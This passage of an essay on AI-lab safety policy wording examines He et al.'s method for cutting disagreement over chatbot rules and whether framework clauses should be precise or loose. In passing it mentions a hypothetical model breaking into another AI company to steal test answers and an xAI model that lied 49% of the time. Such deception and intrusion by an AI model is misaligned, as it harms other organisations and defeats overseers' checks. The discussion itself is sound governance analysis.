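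Without instructions, all five models leaned on average towards the broad reading when the broad and narrow readings gave opposite answers. The human volunteers who judged rules about dogs and shoes had leaned towards the text. The rules differ too much for a fair comparison, since the phrase "humanity's benefit" gives a literal reader little to apply, but a company that asks a model what its framework means shouldn't assume that the public would read it the same way.

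The second remedy was to refine the rules. This time one model played 12 interpreters, each with a different instruction, and a smaller model rewrote the rule to reduce their disagreement. In one method, the smaller model was given three difficult conversations and proposed ten rewrites per round. The researchers kept the rewrite with the lowest entropy and stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if the gains became negligible. In the other, they trained the smaller model by rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original wording. On five rules, the best rewrites reduced average entropy from 0.34 to 0.04 across the 5,000 reserved conversations.

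Some of that agreement came from changing what the rule required. One rule originally told the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewrite told it not to "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The paper's discussion reverses the two versions, though its list of rules is clear.) Seven people checked the rewrites, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the ones the researchers selected. A lawyer would see one, because the rewrite replaced a duty to act with a duty to refrain. A soup recipe automatically complies with the second version, but readers could disagree about whether it complies with the first. The method makes judgments more consistent but, as He and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't guarantee that the new rule matches the rulemaker's intent.

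A company could run a similar test before adopting a clause:

1. Staff write a few dozen short cases near the edges of the clause, including a High cyber model with unmeasured autonomy.
2. Readers who had no part in the drafting decide whether the clause requires safeguards in each case. Some read for wording and some for purpose, and AI models can supplement the people.
3. The drafters look at the cases with the most disagreement and rewrite the clause.
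4. They check that the new wording still requires what they wanted, then test it on new cases.

Readers of OpenAI's clause would hardly have disagreed about a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. If 12 readers had split eight to four over a High cyber model without autonomy, the entropy would have been 0.92, and the drafters would have known where to add a sentence. The worst case matters more than the average because a company has few launches and one misread clause can affect any of them. He et al. also state their general aim as minimising disagreement in the worst scenario, though they minimised an average in their experiments.

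The comparison with chatbot rules has several limits. A safety committee often lacks the fact that matters most, whereas someone judging a chat can see the whole exchange. The experiments tested rules one at a time, but the meaning of OpenAI's clause depended on a neighbouring column, a second table and an appendix, so test readers would need the full document. Models trained on similar text may also agree for reasons unrelated to clarity. One of the most successful rewrites replaced "minimize overall threats to humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and a person might not find the second easier to apply.

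The test readers would also have no stake in a launch. A clause they all understand in the same way may still divide people whose money or reputation depends on it, though the side with the weaker reading would find it harder to defend. Drafters can test only the cases they think of, and a drafter in April 2025 would probably not have thought of a model that breaks into another AI company to steal the answers to a test.

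### The case for looser wording

Precise rules about a fast-moving technology go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic removed several figures from its testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer and the 1% of computing power that staff were to use to bring out a model's full abilities. It explained that specific methods "may become outdated". It also stopped prescribing particular tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In version 3, it dropped fixed lists of future controls as "overly rigid".

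A precise rule can also commit a company to something it later considers a mistake. Anthropic's first policy called for stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and adapt without human help. The company chose that threshold while it was still working out what the threats were. A year later it concluded that models at that level did not need the stricter safeguards, and made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. If a model had reached the threshold sooner, the company would have had to move staff away from more serious risks. A company can also meet an exact figure while defeating the figure's purpose, as xAI did with a model that lied 49% of the time.

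He et al. mention two reasons why legislators leave statutes vague. Nobody can foresee every case, and people who disagree can support the same text if each expects to read it in their own way. The first reason applies fully to AI. The second should worry a company's safety staff. They and the product teams may both accept "sufficiently minimize" because each expects to win the argument about its meaning later, when the people who made the compromise may have left.

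Legislators also choose broad words because amending a statute is slow, a reason that hardly applies to a company. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revised its threshold for automated AI research in two of them after readers raised new cases. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but each attempt gave readers something specific to criticise. Frequent amendment is risky because a company could change a clause the day before a launch that would have violated it. Advance notice and a redline make such a change easier to spot but do not prevent it.

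A company does not have to publish every new practice as a firm rule. For instance, OpenAI presented its September 2026 guidelines for safety documentation during training as an initial version that it expected to evolve. Staff can use the guidelines for a while and find the weak points before the company commits to the wording, but until then outsiders have little to hold the company to.

Loose wording is easiest to defend where drafters lack knowledge, as with "sufficiently minimize". But OpenAI did not need new scientific knowledge to say who decides, what happens when there is doubt, and which document prevails when two conflict.

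Such rules also seem to last longer. Anthropic's first policy provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer and regular updates, and Williams and Freund note that later versions kept these procedural commitments. Version 3.4 still provides for the officer, though most of the technical detail around the post has changed.

When a technical standard has to stay open-ended, its effect depends heavily on who applies it. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is low, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Its policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is significantly redacted. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether the company's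 own argument is strong enough.
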